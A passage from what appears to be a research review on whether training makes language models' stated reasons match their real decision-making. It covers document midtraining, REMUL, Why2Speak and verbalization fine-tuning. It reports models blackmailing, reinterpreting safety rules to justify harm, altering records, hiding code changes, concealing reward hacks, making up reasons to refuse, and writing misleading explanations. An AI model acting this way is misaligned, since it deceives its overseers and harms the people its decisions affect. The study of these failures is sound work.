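Another comparison used three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added more detailed rules. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful act, much as Howe and Carroll's models reinterpreted their constitutions. This happened in 20% of cases for one model and 6% for the other. Explaining the values reduced the rates to 2% and 0%, and adding detailed rules reduced them to 12% and 2%. Both additions also lowered misconduct overall.

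#### Documents that did not help

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents that describe AI systems behaving well and explain why they rejected the alternative, and another on documents about systems behaving badly. The first copy did better on questions close to the documents. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the two copies did about equally well, and in tests where they acted as agents, neither differed clearly from a copy that had seen no such documents.

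The training differed in several ways that might explain this. OpenAI trained a model on stories about AI systems in general, then on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training. Li and colleagues followed their documents with demonstrations of the behaviour, and found that the documents alone had much less effect. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution survived reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning was itself aimed at making the model harmless.

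### Imitating reasons and being paid for them

All this training is mostly imitation. For a prompt x and an example response y, imitation reduces the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the next token in the example. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write that response, and the model gains nothing by finding a more persuasive one. A justification reward, by contrast, reinforces any text that the scorer likes, including excuses that nobody thought of when designing the reward. With imitation, the developer chooses the decision and the reasons together, so the model isn't under pressure to defend a decision that earned its reward in some other way.

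A model trained by imitation could learn to make the right decision and write the right explanation as separate habits, without connecting the two. The training examples also have a justification gap, because Claude wrote them partly in response to an instruction about values that Kutasov and colleagues then deleted. The hope is that the trained model will act on those values without the instruction, much as Cushman suggests people can adopt a reason they invented.

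Models can also imitate the wrong feature of good examples. Google DeepMind tried to teach a model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and the model began asking even about "What is 1+1?". Each example was sensible, but too many of them asked for clarification. In another case, training on conversations without tool use made a model worse at using tools. Google DeepMind warns that a model with this problem may make up a reason for not acting, which can be mistaken for a principled refusal in a test.

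### Whether better conduct shows better reasons

Suppose the bank trains a model on letters that explain why irregular income makes repayment risky, and the model then makes fewer bad loans in a new district. It may have learned to consider whether applicants can keep up the repayments, or it may have become stricter with everybody. The bank could test this with applicants to whom the reason does not apply, such as a seasonal worker with enough savings to cover every winter. A model that acts for the stated reason should approve the loan, while one that is just stricter may not.

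The cheese experiment is good evidence for the first kind of learning, because general caution or politeness can't explain why identical demonstrations led to different preferences. The model's new choices depended on the reasons in the documents. If the model now prefers a chair because it is cheaper, affordability is an actual reason for that choice, even if the model learned the preference from invented blog posts.

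The blackmail tests provide weaker evidence because a change in general character could explain the results. Kutasov and colleagues found that stories about AI systems behaving well reduced misconduct, even though the stories did not involve blackmail. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the prompt gave it a different name. They suggest that teaching part of a character may bring out the rest of it. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) supports this idea more broadly, since training a model on one value also changed its behaviour on others in partly predictable ways. A model that has learned to explain the value of honesty might also become more deferential, and deference alone could stop it from blackmailing anyone.

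Timidity alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the models Anthropic trained on its constitution kept their advantage in admirable conduct as well as in avoiding misconduct. But a better test would vary whether the reason applies. A model that refuses to threaten someone with private information because threats are wrong should still report a theft to the right manager. If it also kept quiet about the theft, it would probably have learned to avoid trouble.

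Models can also learn to state values before they learn to act on them. Google DeepMind's early models could list the traits the documents had taught them but did not reliably show those traits in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap between a model's answers about what Claude believes and its answers about what it believes itself. In the online discussion of *Model spec midtraining*, one reader worried that a model that already knows what it is might treat the documents as a request to play along. Li and colleagues normally avoid this by introducing the documents before the model has learned to be an assistant, but for the blackmail tests they used models that had already learned to be one.

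Good results on one kind of dilemma also don't establish how a model will behave in other kinds. Anthropic has since described agents altering records and hiding a code change in other simulated settings.

### Rewarding reasoning that others can follow

Another approach is to reward reasoning for leading to the answer, whether or not a reader likes it. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, call their version REMUL. A "speaker" model answers a question, and the researchers cut its reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three "listener" models then continue from each cut without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker's reward is the number of listeners' answers that match its own:

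r = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[aᵢⱼ = a],

where a is the speaker's answer and aᵢⱼ is listener i's answer from cut j. The maximum is 9, and a wrong answer can earn it as easily as a right one. Sivakumaran and colleagues therefore added a separate stage of training on correct answers, which left the reasoning out of the loss.

The table shows averages for Qwen3-14B over four sets of reasoning problems. The second column shows how often the model acknowledges a hint, counting only questions where adding the hint changed its answer. The third measures how much mistakes inserted into the reasoning affect the answer, and the last is another model's rating of how readable the reasoning is.

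| Training | Accuracy | Cites the hint | Sensitivity to mistakes | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.70 | 93.2 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.68 | 91.1 |
| Matching listeners only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.74 | 94.7 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.70 | 93.2 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.73 | 94.1 |

REMUL improved every measure slightly. Adding the two rewards together worked less well than keeping them separate, apparently because they conflicted. Most of the gains on the two problem sets tested disappeared when a single randomly chosen listener replaced the varied group.

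The gains in the acknowledgement rate are uncertain. One of the problem sets had only 120 questions, and the rate counts only those where the answer changed, so a few responses could account for a difference of two or three points. The researchers also detected acknowledgements by searching for certain words, so they may have counted passing mentions.

This reward can favour a misleading explanation, as can Hoffmann and colleagues' voucher for explanations that let someone else reproduce an estimate. A model might refuse an applicant because of the address but write only about three weak months in the income record. If the listeners read that and also refuse, the model earns the full reward. It could also earn the full reward by announcing the refusal in its first sentence, or because the listeners see the address in the file and share the model's prejudice about it.

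### Rewarding dependence on one's own reasoning

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, rewarded a model more directly for using its own reasoning. Their model, Qwen3-8B, followed group conversations and decided whether to speak or stay silent. About 13% of the moments called for it to speak, for example to correct a fact. The reward was

r = 1[correct] × (1 + 0.3d),

where d is 1 if the model's decision after its full reasoning differs from its decision when the reasoning is cut short. A correct decision therefore earned 1, or 1.3 if it depended on the rest of the reasoning.

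The bonus did not make the model's decisions depend more on what it wrote, partly because removing text had an effect of its own. Without any reasoning, the model spoke at almost every opportunity. In the untrained model, cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler changed 40.3%. The difference, 12.6 points, is a better measure of how much the content mattered. The bonus was based on the raw effect of cutting, so a model could earn it if its decisions depended on some text being there, whatever the text was about.

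It could also earn the bonus by holding back its decisive point until the end. An adviser with the same incentive might spend the first half of a letter supporting a loan and then refuse it in the second, making that half look essential.

#### Why one training run is not enough

Mendi and Bent trained the model three times with each reward. The table shows the content measure for each run, in percentage points.

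| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| Correct decisions and dependence | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

Someone who compared only the second runs would conclude that the bonus made the reasoning much more important, and someone who compared only the third runs would conclude the opposite. Each figure comes from many decisions and is statistically significant by itself, but testing more decisions from the same run would not show how much results vary between runs. All six figures are below the untrained model's 12.6.

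The bonus may also have had little chance to work because, in the original setup, about 15 of every 16 groups of sampled responses earned identical scores, so the algorithm learned nothing from them. More varied sampling cut that share to about 3 in 16 and did not improve the decisions, but that test didn't measure whether the decisions depended on the reasoning.

#### Stated and internal reasons

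Mendi and Bent also compared the model's stated reason for speaking with the reason given in the dataset, using five categories such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. They matched 37.8% of the time before training, 42.5% after training for correct decisions, and 47.4% after training with the bonus. The explanations described the conversation better after training, but this doesn't show that they were more accurate about why the model spoke.

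To investigate that, the researchers trained probes to read the category from the model's activations and tested them on cases where the model's stated reason differed from the dataset's. At the end of the untrained model's reasoning, the probe matched the stated reason in 40.4% of these cases and the dataset's in 20.2%. But the model had already written its reason by then, so the probe may have detected that text. Before the reasoning began, the probe matched the stated reason in 25.8% of cases and the dataset's in 34.8%.

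Mendi and Bent conclude that the model constructs its stated reason while writing. This fits less well with one result from the model trained for correct decisions, where the probe matched the stated reason 51.2% of the time before the reasoning began, although with 84 cases this could be chance. The categories are also unreliable, since two people who labelled 120 of the explanations agreed on only 38.3% of them.

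A stated reason that forms during the writing can still be genuine if it then affects the decision, as may have happened with Liu's judges who wrote their reasons first. Before this model began reasoning, probes could predict its decision only slightly better than a simple classifier could from the conversation's words. They did no better three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but predicted the decision almost perfectly at the end. This is evidence that the decision wasn't fixed from the start, though the final probe may also have been detecting a conclusion the model had just written.

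### Training models to admit their shortcuts

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained models to disclose an improper influence instead of trying to remove it. Their method, verbalization fine-tuning, comes before reinforcement learning and teaches a model to acknowledge when a cue in the prompt affects its answer. One cue was a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. During reinforcement learning, the cue pointed to the rewarded answer, even if that answer was wrong.

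Siegel (2025) reports in *Beyond the Black Box* that the method raised the rate at which models disclosed such shortcuts from 11% to 94%. Siegel and Turpin explain that without it, models mostly argued for the cued answer as if they had worked it out themselves. The result shows that reinforcement learning need not make a model conceal its shortcuts if the model has already learned to be candid. But the model may still give the wrong answer. This method narrows the justification gap by changing what the model says, whereas Ferreira and colleagues' reward mainly discouraged the use of cues.

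In later experiments, Sivakumaran and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-14B with a direct reward for mentioning hints. Its acknowledgement rate rose from 65.9% to 78.4%, the highest of any version, but its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 46.4% and its answers became less sensitive to mistakes in its reasoning. The model had learned to mention hints without relying more on what it wrote. Turpin and colleagues used fine-tuning instead of a reward for mentions, so this result doesn't show that their method has the same side effect.

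Rewarding a model for acknowledging influences could also produce false acknowledgements. A model that cites the professor's remark in every response would have a perfect acknowledgement rate, even on questions where it would have chosen A without the remark. Testers should therefore count how often the model cites a cue that did not change its answer. They should also test unfamiliar kinds of cue, since a loan model that has learned to disclose its use of addresses may still not disclose its use of accents.

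*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with GEPA, a method that improves a model's performance by rewriting its prompt. Models that learned shortcuts through reinforcement learning mentioned them inconsistently in their reasoning, usually in passing. When GEPA produced prompts that led models to take shortcuts, those prompts often described the shortcuts in detail. Because the new behaviour comes from the prompt, a developer can delete the sentence describing the shortcut and see whether the model stops using it.
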